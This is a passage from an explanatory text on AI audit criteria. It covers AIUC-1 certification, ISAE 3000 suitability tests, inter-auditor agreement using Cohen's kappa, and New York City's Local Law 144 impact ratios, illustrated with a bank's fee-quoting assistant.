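AIUC-1 addresses an AI system's own behaviour more directly than the earlier candidates, which mostly concern how people run the system. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. These systems pursue a goal by taking steps of their own, such as looking up an account or issuing a refund. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society.

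AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, illustrates how a control works with the risk that an agent makes an unauthorised refund. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, within set limits. The company being audited shows how it has configured those tools, what transaction limits it has set, and what records it keeps of the agent's actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. From these steps, an auditor learns what the company intended, what it built and how the agent responded to the test. A management certificate covers only the company's intentions in any depth.

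Auditors accredited by AIUC examine the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. The audit firm Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI now audits the operational controls too. Writing for Schellman in *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) says that a first certification takes most organisations about four to eight weeks, and recommends starting with the agents that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the most harmful possible failures.

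The certificate lasts 12 months, but only if AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a seller of customer service agents. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so a reader needs to know which version a certificate refers to. Testing every three months suits AI better than a yearly audit alone, because a supplier may change its model several times a year, but errors can still go unnoticed between tests. If AIUC tested the bank's assistant in the last week of June, the next test could come as late as the end of September, and by then the assistant might have quoted the old overdraft fee for almost three months.

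AIUC-1 is also less specific about results than its emphasis on testing suggests. One mandatory requirement, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, obliges companies to have outside experts test for hallucinations (invented information) at least every three months. As evidence, companies provide a report covering the risks tested, the method, the findings and the progress on repairs. The requirement sets no maximum hallucination rate, so companies with rates of 1% and 10% could both produce such a report, and a reader would have to open it to see the difference. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and harm to society.

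A vendor seeking the certificate has considerable control over what it covers. Zeltser points out that the standard does not define an AI agent. The vendor can therefore choose both what to call an agent and which agent to submit for certification. A buyer should check that the certified agent, including its tools and data, is the one being sold.

AIUC's many roles are another reason for caution. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders argue that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it would bear losses on agents it had certified too easily.

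The founders' argument has some force for expensive failures, such as an agent that pays out thousands of unauthorised refunds. It is weaker for small errors spread over many people, because a customer misled about a £12 charge is unlikely to cause an insurance claim. Another concern is that, by Sigman's account, AIUC's team helps applicants find and fix gaps in their controls before AIUC tests them. The accredited auditor provides a second opinion on the controls, but the technical results come from a company that has helped the applicant prepare.

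AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns in its submission that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create false confidence across many institutions at once.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The pairing makes sense because SOC 2 covers general controls, such as who can log in, and AIUC-1 adds tests for agents while trying not to duplicate those controls.

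The AICPA's involvement may lead buyers to treat AIUC-1 as an established standard. Under ISAE 3000, that status depends on whether a recognised body of experts issued the criteria through a transparent process. A partnership with such a body doesn't change who wrote AIUC-1 or how they wrote it. An auditor can still use AIUC-1, but should check that it is suitable instead of presuming so. The word "comprehensive" also needs qualifying, because neither SOC 2 nor the hallucination requirement in AIUC-1 sets a limit on wrong answers.

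### Criteria designed for a yes or no

Volunteers at ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation, try to avoid vagueness by drafting audit criteria that an auditor can answer with "complies" or "does not comply". They write separate sets for particular laws, including the EU's data protection rules and the AI Act. The criteria cover both an organisation's governance, such as whether it has a committee for ethical questions about algorithms, and a system's documentation and testing.

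A yes-or-no format makes it easier for two auditors to agree and leaves the company less room to argue that a half-finished measure is good enough. But the format can't determine how good a system should be. A company whose accuracy threshold is far too low can still meet the criterion "The company has set and documented an accuracy threshold." An auditor also has to decide whether ForHumanity is a recognised body of experts with a transparent process. If a regulator approved a particular set of criteria, that would strengthen the case for using it.

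### Matching criteria to the subject matter

The table uses the six kinds of subject matter an AI audit can examine. Its last column shows what an auditor would normally have to add.

| Subject matter | Candidate criteria | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Outcomes from the NIST framework, as a starting point | A definition of the behaviour, a test and a pass mark |
| A deployed system | AIUC-1 for agents; the EU AI Act for high-risk systems; ForHumanity's criteria | Limits on errors, and proof that the tested version is the live one |
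| Outputs over a period | A law that prescribes a calculation, such as New York City's for hiring tools; otherwise, criteria written for the engagement | A rule for judging each output, and a fair sample |
| Controls | SOC 2; the AI Controls Matrix; objectives derived from ISO/IEC 27001 or the NIST framework | Controls specific enough to test |
| A management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | A check that the certificate covers the relevant part of the organisation |
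| A public claim | The claim itself, once its terms have definitions | A source outside the claim that shows what is true |

Most of the established laws, standards and frameworks cover controls and management systems. Audits of models, outputs and public claims rely much more on criteria written for the purpose. Standards bodies can describe a good review process for almost any company, but the criteria for a correct answer about one bank's overdraft fees differ from those for a correct answer about drug doses at a hospital.

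Companies often hold several of these certificates, which can make the coverage look wider than it is. A supplier with ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and a completed AI Controls Matrix may have three sets of evidence that somebody approves changes to its model, but no evidence of how often the model is wrong. An auditor should therefore ask what each certificate adds for the intended users before giving weight to how many there are.

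### Which candidates fail for the bank

The bank's intended users want to know whether the assistant answered questions about fees correctly between July and September. ISO/IEC 42001 fails on relevance because it covers how the bank manages AI, not what the assistant tells customers. Most of the AI Controls Matrix fails for the same reason. For example, a well-drafted supplier contract doesn't show what a customer read in the app. The NIST framework comes closer because it covers whether a system is valid and reliable, but it gives an auditor no way to decide whether a particular answer was right.

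Most of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to a bank's chatbot that explains fees. The Act lists AI that scores a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but it doesn't list this kind of chatbot. The bank's main duty would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, and an auditor could confirm that it had done so without reading any of the chatbot's answers about fees.

Financial regulation looks more promising. A British bank, for example, must take reasonable steps to ensure that its communications with customers are fair, clear and not misleading. This criterion is established and clearly relevant, but it is too vague to pass ICAEW's test. If the assistant gives the right charge for card payments abroad but omits the higher charge for cash withdrawals, one bank might count the answer as clear and another as misleading. The two would then report different error rates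 from identical conversations.

SOC 2 comes closer through its processing integrity category, which covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. The auditor judges accuracy against the company's own objectives, so the bank could set the objective that every answer match the published fee schedule. The auditor would then test the controls meant to achieve this, such as the daily update of the schedule that the assistant reads. That would suit a regulator who asks whether the bank would notice a faulty update. Customers would learn that the bank had sensible controls, but not how many answers were wrong.

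AIUC-1 comes closest to what the bank needs, because it includes tests of what the assistant produces. But its reliability tests cover hallucinations, and an answer can be wrong without being invented. If a fault leaves the old fee schedule in place on 2 July, the assistant may read it accurately and quote last month's overdraft fee. A tester who checks whether answers match the documents supplied to the assistant would find no error. AIUC-1 also provides for tests of risks that a customer has defined, so the bank could ask for tests of outdated fees. That would help, but the tests would still use the tester's questions instead of those the bank's customers asked, and the bank would still have to decide how many errors were too many.

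An audit against ForHumanity's criteria could establish that the bank had set an accuracy threshold and tested against it, but the criteria would not specify the threshold or the correct fee.

A certificate held by the model's supplier isn't enough for a bank, because the supplier has probably never seen details such as the bank's fee schedule. AIUC argues that such certificates can inform a bank's checks, but don't show that the bank has configured and controlled its own use of the system properly.

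The bank therefore needs a criterion written for this engagement, such as the earlier one that ties each answer to the fee schedule in force that day. Existing frameworks can still help. The SOC 2 criteria on changes can help the auditor judge whether the log of updates to the assistant is complete, and AIUC-1's controls can help the bank decide which records of the assistant's lookups to keep. But because the criterion comes from the last source on ISAE 3000's list, the auditor can't presume it is suitable. The fee schedule might be incomplete or have two reasonable readings, so the auditor has to check for such problems before marking any answers.

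## Checking that the criteria are suitable

ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to determine whether criteria, such as the bank's rule that answers must match its fee schedule, are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The auditor considers this before accepting the work and again when planning it. Criteria are easiest to fix at these stages, before anyone has marked an answer.

Criteria need all five characteristics, although some may matter more than others in a particular audit. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, written mainly for audits of sustainability reports, adds that auditors cannot replace any of the five with a characteristic of their own.

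### The five characteristics

| Characteristic | Question for the auditor | Criterion that fails | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Could the result change what the intended users decide? | The assistant replies to 99% of fee questions within three seconds | The fee in each reply matches the published schedule |
| Completeness | What could go wrong for users without affecting the result? | Every amount the assistant quotes appears in the schedule | Each reply gives the right amount and conditions, and the bank also reports how many questions went unanswered |
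| Reliability | Would two auditors working separately reach the same verdict? | The assistant promptly passes complex fee questions to staff | If the schedule does not list the fee in question, the assistant's next reply transfers the chat to staff |
| Neutrality | Who gains from this wording? | An answer is wrong if a customer complained about it and the bank upheld the complaint | An answer is wrong if it does not match the schedule, whether or not anyone complained |
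| Understandability | Would the intended users take the right meaning from the result? | The assistant is at least 98% accurate | At least 98 of every 100 answers state the right fee |

Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make decisions. The bank could measure reply times exactly, but they wouldn't help a customer decide whether to trust a quoted overdraft fee. IRBA's *Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2018), guidance from South Africa's audit regulator, gives the similar example of a company that measures customer satisfaction by counting the calls it returned to unhappy customers. The company learns little from this count, because a returned call may not resolve the complaint.

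Relevance also depends on who the users are. A company's shareholders may need only the pay gap figures that the law requires, while trade unions may also want to know about training and accidents. Users may need to know how uncertain a figure is. The IAASB describes a retailer that surveys its customers about its reputation, and suggests that the results may not be useful to investors unless the retailer also discloses how uncertain they are. The bank's 1.5% error rate also comes from a sample, so the criteria should require the bank to publish the sample's size.

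Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions. The assistant could meet the failing criterion in the table and still quote the cash withdrawal fee to someone who asked about overdrafts, since both amounts appear in the schedule. It could also meet the criterion while declining every difficult question. In an example from the IAASB, a maker of mobile networks publishes a sustainability report that never mentions an investigation into the safety of its masts. Criteria that permit such an omission are unlikely to be complete. Complete criteria can also become incomplete when the audit's scope widens. If the bank adds mortgages to next year's audit, a criterion based on the schedule for personal and business accounts will no longer be enough.

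Reliable criteria let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "Promptly" and "complex" are unreliable because auditors can interpret them differently. For "promptly", one auditor might allow an hour and another a day. The IAASB's guidance describes a hospital regulator that asks for the share of patients who received "an appropriate care package within 7 days after discharge". The regulator has not defined "appropriate" or "care package", or said whether a patient discharged in December and visited in January counts in the old year's figures or the new year's. The IAASB considers this criterion unsuitable as it stands, even though the regulator developed it through a transparent process.

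The bank's fee schedule could cause a similar problem. If it caps overdraft charges at £20 "a month", one auditor might count calendar months and another the periods between statements. The bank has to define "a month" before anyone marks an answer. Some criteria can't be perfectly precise. A company's estimate of its market share will always involve assumptions, but the method can still be reliable if the result is precise enough for its users.

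Neutral criteria produce information that is free from bias. The failing criterion in the table is not neutral, because many customers who receive a wrong answer never find out, and the bank decides which complaints to uphold. It is still easy to apply consistently, because the bank keeps a log of complaints. Criteria can also lose their neutrality if a company changes them from one year to the next to remove bad results.

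Understandable criteria produce information that the intended users can understand. Two auditors with the same manual might agree on what "98% accurate" means, so the criterion could be reliable, but a customer who has never seen the manual might think it means that the quoted fees are within 2% of the real ones.

### The AICPA's shorter list

American auditors judge criteria by four characteristics. According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, the AICPA defines suitable criteria as relevant, objective, measurable and complete. *Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement*, a guide from the audit firm Linford & Company, gives the same four and notes that measurement can be qualitative or quantitative.

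Objectivity means freedom from bias, which the IAASB calls neutrality. Measurability means that the criteria allow consistent measurement, which is close to what the IAASB calls reliability. The overlap is unsurprising, because the AICPA used ISAE 3000 as the foundation for AT-C 105, its general standard for this kind of work, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

The main difference is that the American list has no separate entry for understandability. This probably matters little in a SOC 2 report, since most of its readers are specialists. An auditor reporting to bank customers should still check that the criteria are understandable.

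The AICPA also places more trust in certain issuers. Its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) cite a rule that criteria from a body designated by the AICPA's Council are suitable "by definition". Under ISAE 3000, even established criteria are only presumed suitable, and the hospital example shows how an auditor might overturn that presumption. The AICPA's standards board proposed a revision of AT-C 105 in February 2026, so the rules may change. If adopted, the revision will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

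### Further tests

The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations, or judgements of one person's experiences, as suitable criteria. For example, "Customers should feel well informed" is too vague, and "Our head of customer service finds the answers dependable" is a judgement of one person's experience, even if that person is well placed to know.

A good way to detect vagueness in any criterion is to ask ICAEW's question about laws: could two materially different presentations of the same subject matter both comply? The auditor takes one set of records and tries to write two conflicting reports from it. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 answers state the wrong amount, and another 40 state the right amount but omit a condition that applies to the customer. Under the criterion "the assistant answers correctly", the bank could report an error rate of 1.5% or 5.5%. If the maximum error rate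 is 2%, the assistant passes in one report and fails in the other, and both reports comply. If the criterion also requires answers to include any conditions that apply to the customer, only the 5.5% figure complies.

Users must also be able to see the criteria. A company can publish them or include them with its results, or the auditor can set them out in the report. Some criteria, such as measuring time in hours and minutes, need no explanation because everyone understands them. Others may be available only to particular users, such as the parties to a contract. The auditor must then alert readers to this in the report, and may restrict the report to those users.

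The bank could easily fail the availability requirement. A customer who reads the audit report in November needs the fee schedules that applied from July to September, but the bank's website may show only the current one. The bank should therefore keep the old schedules online with their dates. The requirement also limits how much a company can keep secret to stop developers from training a system to pass. The company can withhold the individual test questions, because they are part of the test procedure, but users still need the rule for deciding whether an answer is right.

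It also matters who chose the criteria. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users selected or helped select the criteria. If users didn't help, the IRBA suggests asking why. It also suggests asking whether the company considered better criteria, and whether managers' pay depends on the result. A bank can't consult every customer, but it could show the draft criteria to a consumer group and ask which harmful answers the criteria would miss.

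### If the criteria are unsuitable

Unsuitable criteria rule out limited assurance as well as reasonable assurance. If the criterion is that answers are "helpful", an auditor who reads 50 conversations instead of 500 still has to decide what "helpful" means.

If the criteria are unsuitable, the auditor can ask the company to fix them, or can narrow the audit to a part of the subject matter that has suitable criteria. If neither is possible, the auditor must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it. Even then, the auditor may not say that the work followed ISAE 3000.

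### Measuring agreement between auditors

Auditors can test a criterion's reliability by having two people apply it separately to the same files. Suppose the bank's draft criterion is that an answer "gives the customer everything needed to understand the fee". Two auditors read the same 100 conversations and pass or fail each one.

| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
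| Auditor A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Auditor A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two auditors agree on 80 of the 100 files, so their observed agreement is 0.80. But two people who pass most files will often agree by chance. Each auditor passes 80% of the files, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a file 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Their chance agreement is therefore 0.68.

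Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far two raters improve on chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The auditors achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement on chance, which is much weaker than "80% agreement" suggests.

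The two auditors disagree about which answers failed, but their failure rates don't show this because both are 20%. Of the 30 answers that at least one auditor failed, both auditors failed only 10.

When errors are rare, kappa can be low even if the auditors agree on almost every answer. Suppose they mark 1,000 answers under a better criterion. Both mark 975 right and 5 wrong, and they split on the other 20, with each auditor marking 10 of those wrong. They now agree on 98% of the answers, and each reports an error rate of 1.5%. But chance agreement is about 0.97, so kappa is only about 0.32. This is slightly lower than before, even though the auditors disagree about far fewer answers, so they should publish the full table alongside kappa.

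The standard requires only "reasonably consistent" measurement, so no single value of kappa makes a criterion reliable. It is more useful to check whether the disagreements could change the conclusion. The error rate is 0.5% if the bank counts only the answers that both auditors marked wrong, and 2.5% if it counts every answer that either auditor marked wrong. The bank would pass either way with a pass mark of 5%, but with a pass mark of 2% the result depends on how it settles the disputed answers, so the criterion would need more work.

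Each auditor should write down a reason for every verdict, so that the disputed files show what to fix. If most of the disputes concern answers that leave out a condition, the criterion needs a clearer rule on conditions. If the disputes follow no pattern, the auditors may need more training or more time. The auditors should test any new wording on fresh files, because they will remember the old ones.

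The auditors in the trial should not be the people who wrote the criterion, and ideally they should come from different firms. Colleagues may share unwritten rules that outsiders would not know. The IRBA advises that results should not depend on the auditor's prior knowledge of the topic.

A high kappa is evidence of reliability, but not of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Two auditors would agree almost perfectly on whether each reply contains a pound sign, even if pound signs were irrelevant to that quality.

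### A framework tested on two AI systems

Few criteria for AI audits have been tested in a published trial. The framework by Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University is a partial exception. They wanted outside assessors to have clear instructions, cover a system from the first idea to monitoring in use, and finish with concrete recommendations.

An assessor first identifies the people responsible for a system, those who use it and those it affects, then interviews them and collects data, code and documents. The criteria are in a "maturity matrix", which has separate rows for the process behind each aspect of the system and for the outcome. The assessor grades each row as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, and fixed rules turn these grades into one overall rating. The rows count equally, so an auditor with particular users in mind would have to consider whether some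 rows matter much more to those users than others.

The researchers tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second. They also gave six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their views.

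The pilots uncovered real problems. One team had not adequately consulted the people its system was supposed to help, and an interviewee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know what the system did for people later on but had no way to find out. Both teams had changed over time, and some interviewees had missed the early decisions or struggled to remember them. The researchers concluded that assessments are especially valuable early in a project.

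Most of the experts thought the framework was sound and covered the right topics. Two saw little risk of assessors making mistakes with it, while three thought errors could arise from assessors' skills, from inconsistent judgements or from not knowing in advance what information they would need. One of those three warned that errors could be "quite severe" for a risky system. Another expert repeatedly called the framework too high-level. One interviewee without a technical background struggled with the questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

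The concern about inconsistent judgements looks justified. In a sample row on whether a system suits an organisation, a system that "somewhat fits" the business model is graded basic, and one that "mostly fits" is graded intermediate. For the process behind it, the descriptions of the top two grades are almost identical, except that the lower one leaves "some room for improvement". Two careful assessors could easily choose different grades. Kim and colleagues describe no trial in which assessors graded the same system separately, so the framework's reliability is unknown.

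There are other reasons to treat the results as preliminary. The researchers ran the pilots themselves and used interviews from the first to help design the matrix. They did not collect material on outcomes, such as the data used or the model's recorded performance, so the pilots tested the outcome rows much less thoroughly than the process rows. They also found the experts through their own networks and referrals. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory. An auditor could reasonably use the interview questions now, but should run an agreement test before relying on the grades.

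### When the characteristics conflict

Improving one characteristic can weaken another. Suppose the bank writes a program that checks whether the amount in each answer matches the schedule. Two auditors who run it will always get the same result, so the criterion is highly reliable. But the program would pass an answer that quotes the right overdraft fee without saying that it applies every day. The bank could instead ask whether the answer would mislead a reasonable customer. That is much closer to what customers care about, but auditors will disagree about it more often.

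It is better to require only the conditions that apply to the account or payment the customer described than to require every condition that the schedule lists beside the fee. Auditors could apply the stricter rule consistently, but it would count some short, accurate answers as wrong. For example, a customer who asks about paying by card in Spain doesn't need the condition for payments in US dollars. Under the narrower requirement, auditors have to read the whole conversation and use some judgement, and an agreement test can show whether they use it consistently enough. The bank can still run the program on every answer and report the result as a separate figure.

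The IAASB points to a similar tension between detail and clarity. Listing error rates for 40 types of fee would help a customer who cares about one of them, but most readers would miss the main result. The bank could give the overall rate first, then the rates for the most common fees, and put the rest in an appendix.

Better criteria can also make results harder to compare over time. The IAASB gives the example of an organisation that counts the people its hygiene training has reached. At first, it multiplies the number of people who enrol by the average family size. Later, it counts only those who finish the course, avoids counting anyone twice, and asks participants how many people they told about it. The new figure is more accurate but may be lower, even if the training reached as many people as before. The organisation should explain the change and, if possible, recalculate the earlier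 figures.

An auditor can give one characteristic more weight than another, but suitable criteria must have all of them to some degree. For example, a perfectly reliable criterion is still unsuitable if it provides none of the information users need.

### Recording the judgement

Because these choices depend on judgement, the auditor should write down the reasons for them. The IRBA suggests that, ideally, a company's own reporting policies explain how its criteria satisfy each characteristic. An auditor can use the same structure and add the weaknesses that remain. For the bank, the final criterion and its record might look like this:

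*An answer is correct if it gives the amount in the bank's published fee schedule on the day of the question, with the conditions that apply to the account or payment the customer described. The bank reports unanswered questions separately.*

| Characteristic | Reason for accepting the criterion | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Customers ask the assistant what they will have to pay | The result does not show what the bank actually charged |
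| Completeness | It covers amounts, conditions and unanswered questions | A £1 error counts the same as a £100 error |
| Reliability | Two auditors marked the same answers separately, and their few disagreements could not change the result | A new type of fee could cause new disagreements |
| Neutrality | Wrong answers count whether or not anyone complained | The bank wrote the schedule that decides which answers are right |
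| Understandability | A group of customers explained the result correctly in their own words | Some may read a past error rate as a promise about the next answer |

The record should also name the intended users, give the date and version of the criterion, and list the alternatives the auditor rejected. Someone who disagrees with the choice can then see which reason to challenge. For example, if a reviewer thinks large errors deserve more weight, the bank could report the average size of the errors as well as their number. The auditor also has to judge suitability again for each audit, since the bank's fees, its customers and the assistant may have changed.

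## Turning a broad requirement into a testable measure

The bank could define a correct answer because it publishes a fee schedule. Many requirements have no such reference to check against. Suppose the bank also uses software to decide which job applicants to interview, and its policy is that the software must not discriminate. An auditor can't test this until somebody decides what counts as discrimination, which groups to compare, and how much discrimination is too much.

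The decisions are easiest to make in this order:

1. Name the harm. An applicant might lose an interview because of her sex, or because a timed video test puts people with a stammer at a disadvantage. These harms need different tests.
2. Choose the quality to measure. For lost interviews, it could be whether men and women get interviews at similar rates, or whether the software predicts equally well which men and which women would do the job well. Software can do well on one and badly on the other.
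3. Choose a metric, such as one group's interview rate divided by another's.
4. Define the groups and the data, including what to do about very small groups and people whose group is unknown.
5. Set a pass mark, or state that there is none.
6. Write down what the measure leaves out.

New York City's law on hiring tools is a useful case because the city made nearly all of these decisions in public, and researchers have since studied the results.

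### What Local Law 144 measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs or promotion in the city. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department held two rounds of public comment before settling the details, and its rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

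The harm in question is "disparate impact", the American legal term for a practice that looks neutral but leaves one group worse off. The quality is how evenly a tool advances different groups, and the metric is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. In the city's example of a tool that screens résumés, 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%) move forward. Each group's ratio is its selection rate divided by the higher of the two rates, which gives 1 for men and 0.98 for women.

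Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score, which half the applicants exceed, and calculates the share of each group that scores above it. These shares, called scoring rates, replace selection rates in the formula. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". It scores 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82.

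The median is a convenient dividing line, but few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median, so the women's ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the women's ratio at the real cut-off is 4% divided by 16%, or 0.25. An earlier draft of the rules compared groups' average scores instead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that both metrics miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores and can understate bias.

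The city uses the demographic categories on the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the sex and race of their workers to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The auditor calculates ratios for the two sexes, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. Auditors can find problems in the combinations that they would miss in the broader groups. In the culture-fit example, the ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women.

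Combining race and sex categories also produces very small groups. The résumé example includes 17 Native American women. Seven move forward, and their ratio is 0.79. If one more had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules therefore let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion, and the employer must still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.

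A limit based on share deals poorly with unreliable numbers. A minimum number of applicants would have worked better, because reliability depends mostly on how many people are in the group. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, easily enough to measure. In the culture-fit example, four Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to report their ratio.

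People of unknown sex or race don't enter the calculations at all. The auditor only has to report how many there are.

The law sets no pass mark. In the culture-fit example, most of the ratios for combined groups are below 0.8, but the rules would still let the employer use the tool. Under this law, the city can fine an employer only for failing to audit, publish or notify, up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

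### The four-fifths rule

Many readers of these audits look for a ratio of at least 0.8. The number comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Whether a ratio falls above or below 0.8 doesn't determine whether an employer has discriminated illegally. A low ratio gives enforcement agencies a reason to look further, and the employer can respond with evidence that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business.

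New York took its calculation from the guidelines but left out their threshold, the four-fifths rule. An audit report is therefore wrong to say that a tool "passed Local Law 144" because every ratio was above 0.8. An auditor may still use 0.8 as a pass mark, provided the report explains that the auditor or the client chose it.

That choice became harder to defend in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their intent. The EEOC then sent a plan to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised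 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that, under its published schedule, the agency aimed to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

The law behind the guidelines would still apply if they were withdrawn. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their results because liability for disparate impact will remain. But an auditor who uses 0.8 can no longer rely on the authority of the agencies that issued it, and should explain why the number suits the audit.

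### How pooling misleads

An impact ratio also depends on which applicants the auditor counts together. Suppose the bank uses the same screening tool for two jobs.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 160 of 500 (32%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 1.59 |

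Women do worse than men in both jobs, with a ratio of 0.75 in each, but they appear to do much better than men when the figures are pooled. The city's formula would then give women, as the highest group, a ratio of 1 and men a ratio of 0.63. A reader would conclude that the tool disadvantages men.

The reversal happens because most of the women applied for job A, where most applicants are accepted, while most of the men applied for job B, where most are rejected. The pooled rates mainly reflect which job people applied for. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

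Pooling jobs can also make an even-handed tool look biased. Suppose a tool selects 80% of both men and women for job A and 20% of both for job B. If 400 men and 100 women apply for job A, and 100 men and 400 women apply for job B, the pooled selection rates are 68% for men and 32% for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.47, although the tool selected men and women at the same rate for each job.

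The simplest remedy is to publish the results for each job. If readers also want a single figure, the auditor can apply each job's selection rates to the same mix of applicants. If half of each sex applied for each job, the rates in the table would give overall selection rates of 50% for men and 37.5% for women, which restores the ratio of 0.75.

Local Law 144 permits audits to pool data across jobs and companies. In the city's résumé example, the tool's vendor supplies data from several employers. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful audit, but a candidate may learn almost nothing from the audit about the employer that posted it.

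The bank's fee assistant could run into the same problem. Suppose that before an update, it gets 4 of 400 simple questions wrong and 60 of 600 complicated ones. After the update, it gets 18 of 900 simple questions wrong and 12 of 100 complicated ones. The assistant has become worse at both kinds of question, but its overall error rate has fallen from 6.4% to 3% because customers are asking a larger share of simple questions.

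### The criterion audit

A formula leaves many decisions open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Lam and colleagues tried to fill some of these gaps with a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider uses public criteria to decide whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other set of norms. They want auditors to have standard training and accreditation, and at least part of the results to be public. The company submits its evidence, and the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a verdict on each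 criterion and on the audit as a whole.

To apply the idea to Local Law 144, they wrote 14 criteria in three groups. Eight concern the disparate impact analysis, and each has sub-criteria for the choices that can change an impact ratio. For example, the company must justify what it counts as a positive outcome, because the ratio for interviews may differ from the ratio for job offers. It must list the settings users can change and their default values, since an employer that raises the minimum score may get different ratios from the same tool. It must also estimate the uncertainty in each ratio.

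If a group's ratio is below 0.8, the criteria require the company to provide evidence of why the group is at a disadvantage, but the low ratio alone does not fail the audit. This is a reasonable compromise where a law sets no pass mark, although it depends on the auditor being willing to reject a weak explanation.

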